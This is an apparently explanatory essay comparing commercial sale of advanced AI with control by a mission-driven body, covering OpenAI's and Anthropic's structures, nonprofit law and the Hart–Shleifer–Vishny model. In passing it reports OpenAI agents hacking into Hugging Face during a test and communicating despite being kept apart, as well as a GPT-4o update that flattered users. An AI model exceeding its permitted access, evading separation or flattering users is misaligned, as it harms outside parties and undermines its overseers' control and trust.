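# Should advanced AI be sold as a product or controlled by a mission-driven body?

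## What it means to sell advanced AI and what it means to control it

A small number of companies, most of them American, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They fund this work by selling access to the systems and shares in the companies. Some people think this should continue however capable the systems become, as long as governments set the rules. Others want decisions about the most capable systems to rest with a body whose first duty is to a public mission, because they expect a seller to face pressure to release a system before anyone has shown that it is safe.

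OpenAI has tried both approaches. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, described its founding as a stand against the idea that giant corporations must control powerful new technology. In July 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft. In the announcement (OpenAI, 2019), Greg Brockman wrote that the research needed a lot of capital for computing power and that the most obvious way to cover the costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus."

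If advanced AI research costs more than donors will give, somebody has to sell something to fund it. But a product brings customers, deadlines and competitors, and the people running the organisation will spend their time on these. Defenders of selling accept this change of focus and rely on public rules to contain its effects, while opponents think the change itself is the danger.

In 2019 OpenAI decided to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies, and Microsoft (2019) announced that it would be the preferred partner for commercialising them. Licensing is still a form of selling, although OpenAI chose what to sell and to whom. Less than four years later, it was also selling ChatGPT by monthly subscription.

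### AGI and transformative AI

The phrase "pre-AGI" depends on a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI has used more than one. Its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). The July 2019 announcement instead described a system that masters a field to the level of a world expert, and masters more fields than any one human. A program could meet the Charter's definition by doing ordinary office work reliably without being a world expert in anything, while a brilliant adviser that needed a person involved at every step would not.

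Willison recounts a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news outlet, that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft also defined AGI. Under the reported definition, AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The definition matters most when a contract makes someone's rights begin or end at AGI, because whoever applies it then decides who holds those rights.

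In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) uses "transformative AI" to mean AGI capable enough to have profound effects on the economy, the labour market and national security "if fully deployed". On this definition, a system can be transformative even if nobody outside its developer has used it.

### Four rights

Arguments about "commercial" AI tend to conflate four kinds of rights. Control rights are the power to decide what a developer builds, releases, withholds or shuts down. Income rights are the claim to the profits a system earns. Access rights are permission to use a system, or to hold its methods and its weights (the numbers produced by training that make up the model). Transfer rights are the power to pass any of these rights to someone else, and they determine whether the current arrangement lasts after the present holders sell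 or leave.

Company law already lets people separate a claim on profits from control. Bostrom sketches an AGI company with three classes of share, all with a claim on profits but carrying, for illustration, one, ten and a thousand votes per share. Two investors could put in the same money and expect the same return while one of them had a thousand times as many votes.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a working example on a much larger scale. Mascarenhas and Lipschultz reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* that in November 2026 it became the first frontier laboratory (a developer of some of the most capable models in existence) to list its shares on a stock exchange. A software firm might pay to use Claude, for example, and a pension fund might have bought shares at the offer price of $83.

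The software firm has an access right, which lets it send Claude work and use the answers for as long as it pays and keeps to the terms. The firm has no claim on Anthropic's profits, does not hold Claude's weights and has no say over the next model.

The pension fund has an income right, which is a claim on any dividends the directors declare. Each of its Class A shares also carries one vote, but the votes decide very little. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the filing American securities law requires before a public share sale, describes on its cover pages two special classes of share that outweigh them. The Class F share belongs to a company of the seven co-founders and carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Class T belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees without a financial stake, and elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's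 *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Neither class has any economic rights, so both give control without income. Amazon and Google have the reverse in their Class N shares, which carry an economic stake but no vote, according to the shareholder table in Vonk's *Anthropic goes public* (2026).

When a holder sells a Class N share to an unaffiliated buyer, the share generally converts to Class A, which gives the buyer a vote that the seller did not have.

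Anthropic's management, under the board, decides whether to release a model. The trust influences that decision only indirectly, because it can elect and remove its directors but cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which draws on the prospectus. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Either way, insiders rather than outside shareholders have the final say.

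Anthropic sells access to its AI and a claim on its income, and in both respects it is as commercial as any software company. Investors who buy shares on the exchange do not get control of the release decision. But some people hold both control and a financial stake. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, although the co-founders' Class F share pays nothing, each of them also owned more than 240 million ordinary Class A shares at the end of September 2026, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The trustees, who have no such stake, are the only holders of control whose wealth does not move with the company's.

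### To whom the directors answer

Whoever controls advanced AI does so under some legal form, and the forms differ mainly in whom the directors owe a fiduciary duty to and who can enforce it. A fiduciary duty is the obligation of someone who manages another's affairs to act in that other's interest. For company directors, it has two main parts: care, which means informing themselves and attending to the business, and loyalty, which means not putting their own gain first.

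| Legal form | Whose interests the directors or officials must serve | Who can enforce the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corporation | The corporation and its shareholders | Shareholders, by suing or by electing other directors |
| Nonprofit corporation | The purpose in its founding documents; it has no shareholders | Chiefly the state attorney general |
| Public benefit corporation | Shareholders' financial interests, the people whom its conduct affects and a named public benefit, in balance | Shareholders above a minimum holding, under Delaware law |
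| State agency | The public, within the statute that set it up | The legislature, the executive and the courts |
| International body | Its member states' common purpose, under a treaty | The member states; national courts usually cannot hear the case |

Google's parent, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. OpenAI went from a nonprofit to a "capped-profit" hybrid, which limited investors' returns to a fixed multiple of their investment, and then to a public benefit corporation. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation that also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the three because they have different legal forms despite very similar stated missions.

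A state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, acts for the public in overseeing charities, because a charity has no owners to sue its directors and the people it exists to help usually have no standing to do so. The attorney general can demand records, go to court to remove directors who abuse their position, and challenge a deal that moves charitable assets into private hands for less than they are worth. But the attorney general does not run the charity. The office can question whether directors have betrayed the charity's purpose, but would have a hard time challenging their honest judgement that a particular model was ready for release.

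Lévesque quotes OpenAI's Charter: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." This commitment has legal force only to the extent that some document obliges the directors to follow it and a particular person or office can take them to court if they do not, since humanity itself cannot sue.

American law gives the boards of ordinary for-profit companies considerable latitude to weigh things other than immediate profit, as Bostrom points out, so Alphabet's directors could hold back a dangerous product without first converting the company to a public benefit corporation. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the public benefit form as allowing a board to pursue the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of those the company affects and the public mission together. Unlike ordinary boards, the directors of a public benefit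 corporation must balance all three, though they largely decide how much weight each one gets.

Lévesque thinks the differences matter little in the end, and that all three companies resolve tensions between mission and money in favour of money. This is a claim about how the companies behave, so reading their charters can't settle it.

### Ways of selling a model

The most familiar form of sale is a subscription, in which the customer pays a monthly fee to use a finished product, such as a chatbot, that runs on computers the developer controls or rents. Programming access, usually through an application programming interface (API), lets the customer's own software send requests to the model, and the customer pays according to use. Anthropic's usage-based revenue has grown faster than its subscription revenue. Between January and September 2026, customers who pay by use brought in $24.2 billion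 more than in the same months of 2025, while subscribers brought in $6.5 billion more, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Five customers accounted for about a quarter of all revenue in those months.

In both cases the developer keeps the weights and can alter the model, watch for misuse or cut a customer off. A licence can also let another company hold the model and build on it. Willison records that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 and became non-exclusive in April 2026. The contract determines how much control OpenAI keeps over such a licensee.

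A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, often without charge. This is the only form of access that nobody can revoke. People who have a copy can run it on their own machines, remove its safeguards and pass it on, even if the licence forbids this. A developer can be nonprofit without being cautious. A mission-driven body that gave its weights away would earn nothing from them but would give up more control than a company selling subscriptions.

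Buying shares in the developer does not give the buyer use of the system. Anthropic (2026) announced on November 20 that its offering had closed at 1.127 billion shares, which at $83 each comes to about $93.5 billion. The buyers paid for profits that may come later. According to the prospectus, which Vonk quotes, the company expects to pay no dividend "in the foreseeable future". A contract can also provide a right to income without any shares. For example, OpenAI owes Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap.

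### Use inside the company and release

A developer can also use a model internally without releasing it. Its engineers can have the model write software, run experiments or help train the next model, and they can do so for months before a launch or with no launch planned. Release happens by degrees, from access for a few chosen testers, to access for paying customers, to weights that anyone can download.

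In the letter accompanying the prospectus, Anthropic's founders give the example of a model they first held back from wide release because its abilities in cyberattack and defence had gone too far, Vonk reports. Keeping it off the market did not by itself settle what the company could do with it internally.

Using a model internally may turn out to be more valuable than selling it. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A developer that did could profit enormously from a model it never sold. An unreleased model could also cause harm, since a thief can steal its weights and it can act outside its instructions during a test.

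A rule that applies only at the point of sale would cover none of this. Governments could set rules that apply earlier. Under the arrangement Bostrom describes, the American government could halt the development of more advanced models until they meet safety and security standards. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems", Anews reported. Making such a pledge is a use of control rights over the whole life of a model, and the pledge lasts only as long as the people who hold those rights choose to keep it.

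### Five positions

People in the dispute combine these rights in five main ways.

- A body with a public mission should hold control and should not depend on sales, which was OpenAI's position at its founding.
- Companies should build, own and sell even AGI, with shares open to investors around the world and governments setting the rules, as Bostrom proposes under the name "open global investment".
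- One government or several should own the leading project, an approach for which Bostrom cites Leopold Aschenbrenner on an American effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar on international bodies modelled on the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite organisation Intelsat.
- A company may sell both access and shares so long as its legal form and a special class of shareholder hold it to a mission, which is Anthropic's arrangement.
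- A developer may sell its weaker systems and keep the most capable ones off the market, the position OpenAI took in its 2019 licence to Microsoft and, on Willison's reading of the new terms, abandoned in April 2026.

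## The case for leaving control with a body bound to a mission

OpenAI's founders wanted a body with a public mission to control AGI, and some of its former employees still do. Their argument has five steps:

1. Mistakes with the most capable AI systems could harm people who neither buy the systems nor own shares in the developer.
2. Nobody can write everything that safety requires into a contract, and buyers cannot check it for themselves.
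3. An owner who lives off the profits will economise on whatever the contract leaves out.
4. A body that has no owners, and that a public official can hold to its duty in court, will economise less.
5. Such a body should therefore keep control of these systems and refuse to sell it at any price.

Economists developed versions of the argument's middle steps for hospitals and prisons decades before companies sold chatbots. The conclusion also relies on charity law, which limits what a charity's directors may sell.

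### Harm to people outside the sale

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not for Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigns over OpenAI's structure, says about 1,200 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. Hugging Face had not ordered these agents and had no chance to refuse them.

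The coalition's first open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), quotes a statement on OpenAI's website that a superintelligent AGI with the wrong goals "could cause grievous harm to the world". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also signed a public statement listing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Cars and chemical plants also hurt bystanders, and ordinary companies make and run them. Governments set safety rules and make the companies pay for the damage they cause. But a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, so after a large enough disaster the victims would bear most of the loss. Rules can prevent harm, but only if somebody knows what to put in them. The case for a mission-driven body therefore depends on how much of what makes AI safe can be written into a rule or a contract.

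### Safety that nobody can write down

In 1980 the legal scholar Henry Hansmann proposed that nonprofits exist in some trades because of a problem he called contract failure. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) calls this the leading economic theory of why nonprofits exist. A patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency, for example, can't shop around or judge the treatment, and has reason to fear that a seller will skimp. A nonprofit may not distribute its profits to the people who run it, so they gain less from skimping and the patient has more reason to trust them. Donors have a similar problem. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of someone who pays for famine relief in a distant country and can't see what the money buys.

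In both examples the person at risk is the person who pays. A bystander harmed by an AI system may never have dealt with its developer, and so cannot switch to a nonprofit as a customer could. Ellman (1982), in *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, thought that contract failure explained the needs of donors but confused the analysis of customers. On his view, the theory would fit the donors who gave the OpenAI nonprofit $130.5 million much better than it fits a ChatGPT subscriber, who can see whether the answers are any good. Hansmann's theory gives bystanders a reason to distrust a seller, but no reason to expect the market to produce a nonprofit that protects them. Somebody would have to set one up, or stop an existing one from giving up that role for money.

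In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) studied the same difficulty with a government as the buyer. They asked when it should run a service itself and when it should pay a contractor, using prisons as their main case.

Prison contracts can be very detailed. The American Correctional Association had 463 standards for adult prisons, which covered even the number of calories in meals. Its standard on physical force allowed it as a last resort in "justifiable self-defense" and a few other situations, but left guards to judge when those situations had arisen. Over fifteen months in Tennessee, a private prison reported 214 injuries to prisoners and staff, while two comparable state prisons reported 21 and 51. The state rated all three prisons highly and played down the difference because the prisons might have recorded injuries differently. Hart and colleagues treat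 the figures as suggestive, which seems right for a sample of three.

Public rules have the same gaps. Hart and colleagues point out that one can treat any regulation as an incomplete contract between the government and the company. A regulator could require an AI developer to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, but it would have more trouble specifying how hard the testers must try or which unusual results should stop a launch.

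Information can improve, though. Hwang and Lund note that parents once had few ways to judge a college and now have rankings and paid advisers. Independent testers could do something similar for AI, at least for the dangers they already know how to measure. A contract would probably be harder to write for a danger nobody has thought to test for.

### What an owner gains by cutting corners

In Hart and colleagues' model, a single manager runs a facility such as a prison. The manager can work on finding ways to cut costs, which usually also lower quality, or ways to raise quality. The contract can't cover these ideas because nobody can foresee them all. Once an idea turns up, the manager and the government can both see its effects but couldn't prove them to a court. The outcome then depends on who holds the "residual control rights", the power to decide whatever the contract leaves open.

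A manager who owns the facility can cut costs without asking anyone and keeps all the savings. To get paid for an improvement, the manager has to renegotiate with the government, and in the model they split the gain equally. If the government owns the facility, the manager needs its permission for both kinds of change. The government will consider the damage to quality before it agrees to a cost cut. But it can also replace the manager and still use part of the idea, so the manager gets at most half of the gain.

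In the model's notation, *e* is effort on cutting costs and *i* is effort on improving quality. A cost cut saves *c(e)* and does damage *b(e)*, and an improvement is worth *β(i)*. Society does best if the manager keeps adding effort until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs:

- **Best for society:** c′(e) − b′(e) = 1 and β′(i) = 1
- **Private owner:** c′(e) = 1 and ½β′(i) = 1
- **Public employee:** (λ/2)[c′(e) − b′(e)] = 1 and (λ/2)β′(i) = 1

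Here λ runs from 0 to 1 and measures the share of an idea's value that would be lost if the government replaced the employee. The private owner's condition leaves out the damage term b′(e), so a private owner cuts costs too far. The owner also puts too little into quality, because half of the benefit goes to the government. A public employee puts too little into both cost-cutting and quality.

Suppose a cost cut and an improvement each take 10 units of effort and bring 30 units of benefit. The cost cut also does 25 units of damage, so society loses 5 if the manager pursues it, but gains 20 from the improvement.

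| Who runs the facility | Manager's gain from the cost cut | Manager's gain from the improvement | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner | 30 − 10 = 20, so goes ahead | 15 − 10 = 5, so goes ahead | +15 |
| Public employee whom nobody can replace (λ = 1) | 2.5 − 10 = −7.5, so does not | 15 − 10 = 5, so goes ahead | +20 |
| Public employee who is easier to replace (λ = ½) | 1.25 − 10 = −8.75, so does not | 7.5 − 10 = −2.5, so does not | 0 |

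The private owner makes a harmful cut but still does more for society than the easily replaced employee, who does nothing. In the general model, private ownership always costs less, but quality can be higher or lower.

Shortening testing is the closest equivalent to cutting costs for an AI developer, because launching a model a month earlier brings in an extra month of revenue. A developer that owns its model can make that choice alone and keep the extra revenue, while other people bear part of the risk.

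A seller with a bad reputation loses customers, and Hart and colleagues accept that this can solve the problem. If customers can judge quality and choose among competing sellers, a private seller has exactly the right incentives and the government doesn't need to step in. This probably works for the qualities that AI customers notice, such as accurate answers and working code. Customers have much less reason to pay for a lower risk that the next model harms strangers, and few could tell whether the risk had fallen.

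### Where AI fits the model and where it does not

Hart and colleagues find that public ownership is better when two conditions hold. First, the damage from cost cuts must be nearly as large as the savings. Second, either improvements must matter little or public employees must be about as motivated to make them as private owners. They think prisons come close to meeting both conditions. They favour private rubbish collection, because careless collectors do little lasting damage.

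AI seems to meet the condition about damage, and may go beyond it. The model assumes that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. Hart and colleagues call this an important assumption and admit that it could fail, for example in a prison that doesn't train its guards. A developer that skipped a month of tests and released a model that helped cause a disaster would be a far more extreme case.

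But innovation matters enormously in AI, which counts against a mission-driven body. Hart and colleagues favour private weapons makers both because innovation matters in weapons and because a government can require a weapon to meet set performance standards. Many of the improvements AI needs are also improvements in safety, such as better ways to test a model or control what it does. A cautious laboratory with poorly motivated staff might cut fewer corners but invent fewer of these methods. The economic model can't determine which effect is larger without estimates of both, and nobody has good ones.

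Hart and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about who should hold weapons once they are built. They argue that the armed forces and nuclear weapons should stay in public hands, because a private owner could threaten to withhold the weapons in an emergency, or even to use them, unless the government paid. A general could make the same threat, but the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. It would have to wait for a private company to clearly breach its contract, and by then it might be too late.

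An AI developer that sells subscriptions keeps the model's weights and runs the model itself, whereas a weapons maker hands over what it builds. This is a reason to separate invention from control. OpenAI's 2019 structure tried to do so within one organisation, with a company that raised money and built the models and a nonprofit board that had the final say.

The comparison with a government is limited, because Hart and colleagues begin with a public-spirited government that pays for the service, and a charity has neither voters nor taxes. When they drop the assumption of good intentions, the results depend on how politicians misbehave. Corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a private owner will pay a larger bribe, while politicians who hand out jobs to supporters keep too much in public hands. A charity's board can fail in other ways, for instance by deferring to the executives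 it is supposed to oversee.

### Whether a body without owners is more careful

The greatest doubt is whether a body without owners would be more careful. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (spring 2026) disputes Hansmann's reasoning, arguing that poor quality takes less effort as well as less money, so a nonprofit's managers can benefit from it by working less even though they can't keep the profits. Dishonest people can also set up nonprofits, so the legal form is a poor sign of honesty. *Agents Without Principals* adds that without shareholders demanding profits, an organisation can become wasteful or spend money on things its supporters would not have chosen.

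Leaders of AI laboratories are more likely to want to be first than to be lazy, and a ban on distributing profits does nothing to curb that ambition. Altman already wanted to be first in 2015, before OpenAI existed and before he had any investors to please. He wrote in an email that year that if AI was coming anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

Hwang and Lund argue, without relying on Hansmann, that a definite purpose can serve some of the functions of shareholders in an ordinary company, because it gives managers a goal and motivates employees. They point to successful foundation-controlled businesses, including the brewer Carlsberg. They also cite research finding that about 0.9% of American for-profit hospitals closed each year, while the rate for nonprofits was 0.7 percentage points lower. This is good evidence that a business can survive without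 ordinary shareholders in charge, but it is little evidence that such a business takes fewer risks with other people's safety. The record of other dangerous industries is a better guide to that question.

The open letter relies more on who can enforce a nonprofit's duties than on the character of nonprofits. When the coalition wrote the letter, OpenAI's nonprofit board had a duty to the charitable purpose, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could sue to enforce it. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation can also sue, but they have a financial reason to press for more weight on profit.

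The letter also lists OpenAI's failings, including reports that it rushed safety tests to meet a launch date and did not give a safety team the computing power it had promised. All happened while the nonprofit was in control. The signatories respond in a footnote that if OpenAI broke its commitment, officials should enforce it, not remove it. That is a fair legal answer, but in giving it the signatories concede that an enforceable duty does little until somebody enforces it.

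The coalition raises a similar worry in its September 2026 update about the structure created by OpenAI's October 2025 settlement with the two states. Citing the Hugging Face attack, Not for Private Gain warns that the nonprofit may not be overseeing the company as independently as it was meant to under the agreements. The strongest supporters of control by a mission-driven body are therefore not satisfied with the leading example of one.

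### The open letter and its six safeguards

The coalition published its first letter in April 2025, when OpenAI planned to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. It addressed the letter to Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware. The signatories included ten former OpenAI employees, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the law professor Lawrence Lessig, and Oliver Hart, who had built the prison model with Shleifer and Vishny.

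The signatories' legal argument starts from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which give its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose, and the signatories argue that the purpose must come first if the two conflict. They rely on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case where the court held that the people who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect the charity's assets. Those people have no power to take an action that clearly threatens the purpose, even if directors with no personal interest in the action have approved it.

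The letter identifies six safeguards that the plan put at risk. OpenAI changed the plan on May 5 and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The coalition reviewed the six safeguards again in a second letter, assuming that OpenAI would follow the default rules of Delaware law wherever it had not said otherwise.

| Safeguard in the existing structure | Would it survive the April plan? | Would it survive the May plan? |
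|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | Not by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, and the attorneys general can enforce it | No | Not by default |
| Investors' profits stop at a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Reportedly not | No |
| Independent directors hold a majority on the board | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | Not by default | Not by default |
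| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a safer project that is close to AGI | Unknown | Unknown |

The nonprofit could keep control of the company and still lose the first two safeguards. In its May letter, Not for Private Gain (2025) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against the public benefit, whoever elects them. If the nonprofit dismissed directors for putting profit first, their replacements would have the same duty and might have to make the same decision. A shareholder with most of the votes can choose directors but does not run the company. Large shareholders can sue to enforce the public benefit, but the coalition found no reported case of this in more than a decade.

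The coalition proposed that the company's founding certificate give its directors a primary duty to the mission. It also wanted either a nonprofit board that could dismiss the company's directors and executives, or another enforcer at least as independent as the attorneys general.

OpenAI's Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI made this promise because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. Keeping the promise could cost investors almost all the money they had put in. A board whose only duty is to the mission can still keep it, but doing so would be much harder to justify for a board that has to balance the mission against shareholders' interests.

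However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival counts as value-aligned, and it has a strong incentive to decide that none does. The signatories asked the attorneys general to find out whether OpenAI thought humanity would be in danger if any other leading company built AGI first. They also cited the promise to rebut the argument that OpenAI must restructure to beat China. They wrote that if the priority is for an American organisation to build AGI first, OpenAI could give its staff, computing power and methods to another American company or to the government.

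### Why the signatories say money cannot replace control

OpenAI offered the nonprofit shares in the new company at a fair valuation and said this would make it one of the best-resourced charities in history. The signatories replied that the price was irrelevant. Courts require a charity to use its assets for its own purpose, and OpenAI's nonprofit exists to influence how AGI turns out. To replace what it gave up, it would have to use the money to buy similar influence over another leading developer, which the signatories think is no longer possible. OpenAI proposed to spend the money on health care, education and science. The signatories compared this to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works.

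They also cite a 2002 Pennsylvania case about the trust that controls the Hershey chocolate company and supports a school for poor children. The trust wanted to sell its controlling stake, the state's attorney general sued to stop it, and the court doubted that even a premium price would make up for the loss of control. Hwang and Lund cite later work by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, who argued that blocking the sale left the trust with too much of its money in one company and made society worse off.

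Their criticism is weaker when applied to OpenAI's nonprofit. A trust can usually fund a school as well with a varied portfolio as with a chocolate company. But the nonprofit's purpose concerns AGI itself, so controlling the company is much closer to what the nonprofit exists to do.

Even so, "at any price" goes too far as a general rule. Control of a laboratory helps the mission only while the laboratory is near the frontier, and OpenAI said that its structure made it harder to attract investors and staff. If a nonprofit would lose its influence anyway for lack of money, it might do better to sell while its stake could still secure concessions, such as binding safety conditions on the new owner. The signatories answer that OpenAI accepted competitive disadvantages when it chose this structure, and that it never explained why giving investors simpler shares required the nonprofit to give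 up control.

The signatories' legal argument also covers only organisations that are already charities. Google never promised donors that it would put humanity first, so charity law gives no grounds for taking control away from it. The signatories say in a footnote that a commercial company could, in principle, build AGI responsibly. Anyone who wants mission-driven control of every leading developer must rely on the economic argument, including the doubtful claim that a body without owners takes more care.

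### The nonprofit commission's different reason

In April 2025, while it still needed Bonta's approval for the restructuring, OpenAI also set up a commission to advise on its nonprofit. Fortune (2025) suggested that the timing and the well-known members meant the commission might be only partly about philanthropy. The members included labour organiser Dolores Huerta and Apple director Monica Lozano. OpenAI's board said the commission would gather views on how OpenAI's philanthropy could address long-term problems, and OpenAI called the findings independent.

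In its report that July, the commission went beyond philanthropy and concluded that OpenAI should stay under nonprofit control because AI is "too consequential" to leave to corporate interests alone, according to UNB. In *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence*, Huerta, Lozano and colleagues (2025) also urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's independence and its commitment to safety.

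Daniel Zingale, who convened the commission, said that neither business nor government should control AI on its own, Newsday reported. In his view, a nonprofit makes room for democratic participation. This would favour a mission-driven body even if companies were just as careful, and it also counts against handing control to a state.

But the nonprofit form doesn't give the public a say. Hwang and Lund describe the typical nonprofit board as self-perpetuating, meaning its members choose their own successors. Public participation would need a further arrangement, such as board seats that the public fills. OpenAI was free to ignore the commission's recommendations.

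## The case for selling advanced AI under public rules

Supporters of selling advanced AI want governments to treat it much as they treat medicines or aircraft, which companies sell under safety rules. Their case doesn't depend on companies being careful by nature. They argue that developers find a system's faults by putting it into use, that customers pay for reliable systems, that competition stops any one body from holding all the power, and that ordinary company law has held up through long use, while new institutions have not. These arguments are independent of one another, but all of them rely on governments stepping in where the market gives sellers no reason to take care.

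### Learning from use

Iterative deployment means releasing successively stronger systems so that developers and society learn from each one before the next arrives. OpenAI first made the full case for it in February 2023, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so nobody could plan all the safeguards in advance. Releasing weaker systems first would reveal problems while the stakes were low and make it less likely that humanity ever had only "one shot to get it right".

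Society would also learn. People could try the systems, the economy could adapt in stages, and legislators could write rules for systems they had seen working. OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which is an argument against a cautious laboratory staying well behind the frontier.

Public use can reveal faults that a developer's tests miss. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but complaints arrived within days and OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had thought before the launch that the model felt slightly off. The mistake was easy to undo, but a more cautious seller might have caught it earlier.

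Learning from releases works only when mistakes are reversible. A company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters users, but withdrawing a model would not eliminate a pathogen that a customer had already made with the model's help. People also need enough time between releases to learn from each one. The argument covers only models that a developer releases. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a more gradual launch to customers would not have prevented the attack.

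In 2023, OpenAI attached its own conditions, promising to change its plans significantly if the harm from releases, such as helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race, outweighed the benefits. It also pointed to its cap on investors' returns, which was meant to give the company less reason to "risk deploying something potentially catastrophically dangerous". The cap no longer exists, so anyone who makes the same argument today needs public rules to reduce the incentive to take that risk.

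### What customers and employees reward

Dario Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). He argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that the world needs models with the same qualities to avoid disaster.

The claim is most convincing for AI agents. A bank that lets an agent move money wants it to stay within its instructions, and the methods that keep it there may also help people control a far more capable system. Customers' interests overlap less with public safety when the risk is to strangers. The bank has little reason to pay to prevent another customer from using the same model to design a weapon.

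Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also thinks a developer can use the market to improve its rivals, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect. Skilled recruits can probably judge a laboratory's practices better than its customers can, so pressure from recruits may partly make up for buyers knowing too little to hold developers to safe practices. However, the evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting.

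Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much it matters. His larger objection is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to lead on safety, which encourages rivals to race on both, while even its best practices remain "woefully inadequate".

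Amodei concedes some of this. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and accepts that a leading company speeds up the whole field. He also says Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. If so, that is to the company's credit, but it also means safety was not always profitable.

### Competition and restraint

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended commercial competition in the company's November 30, 2026 statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". A customer who dislikes one company's prices or restrictions can go to another. If a single body had the only advanced system, everyone who needed it would depend on the judgement of that body's leaders, however good its mission.

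TechRadar's *We will learn quickly and course correct* quotes Altman as having written earlier in the year that power could end up either with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence" or with people in a decentralised way. Selling access spreads power only up to a point, because subscribers can use a model but have no say over what the developer does next, and only a few companies are at the frontier.

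Bostrom admits that competition also has a drawback. If several companies are building AGI and one refuses to develop a harmful product, another might develop it and take the profits. A leading company also has less room to pause and test whether a new model does what its staff intend if a less careful rival is close behind. Bostrom sees this as a reason to have one AGI company, or very few, though he does not commit to either.

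The gaps between companies are small. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve safeguards. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Customers benefit when rivals are this close, since no company can exploit them for long, but a company that holds back for safety can quickly fall behind. A rule that bound every company at once would remove much of that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same government.

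### How open global investment would work

Bostrom's open global investment (OGI) model is the most detailed plan for commercial ownership of AGI. It allows for one AGI company or several, in the United States or elsewhere.

In his main example, a single American company lists its shares on a stock exchange. Private investors, pension funds and the investment funds of foreign states buy them. Even rival powers could invest, perhaps up to 20% per country. Charities with a duty to benefit humanity would ideally own a significant portion. The board would meet more often than usual and have its own means of checking on management.

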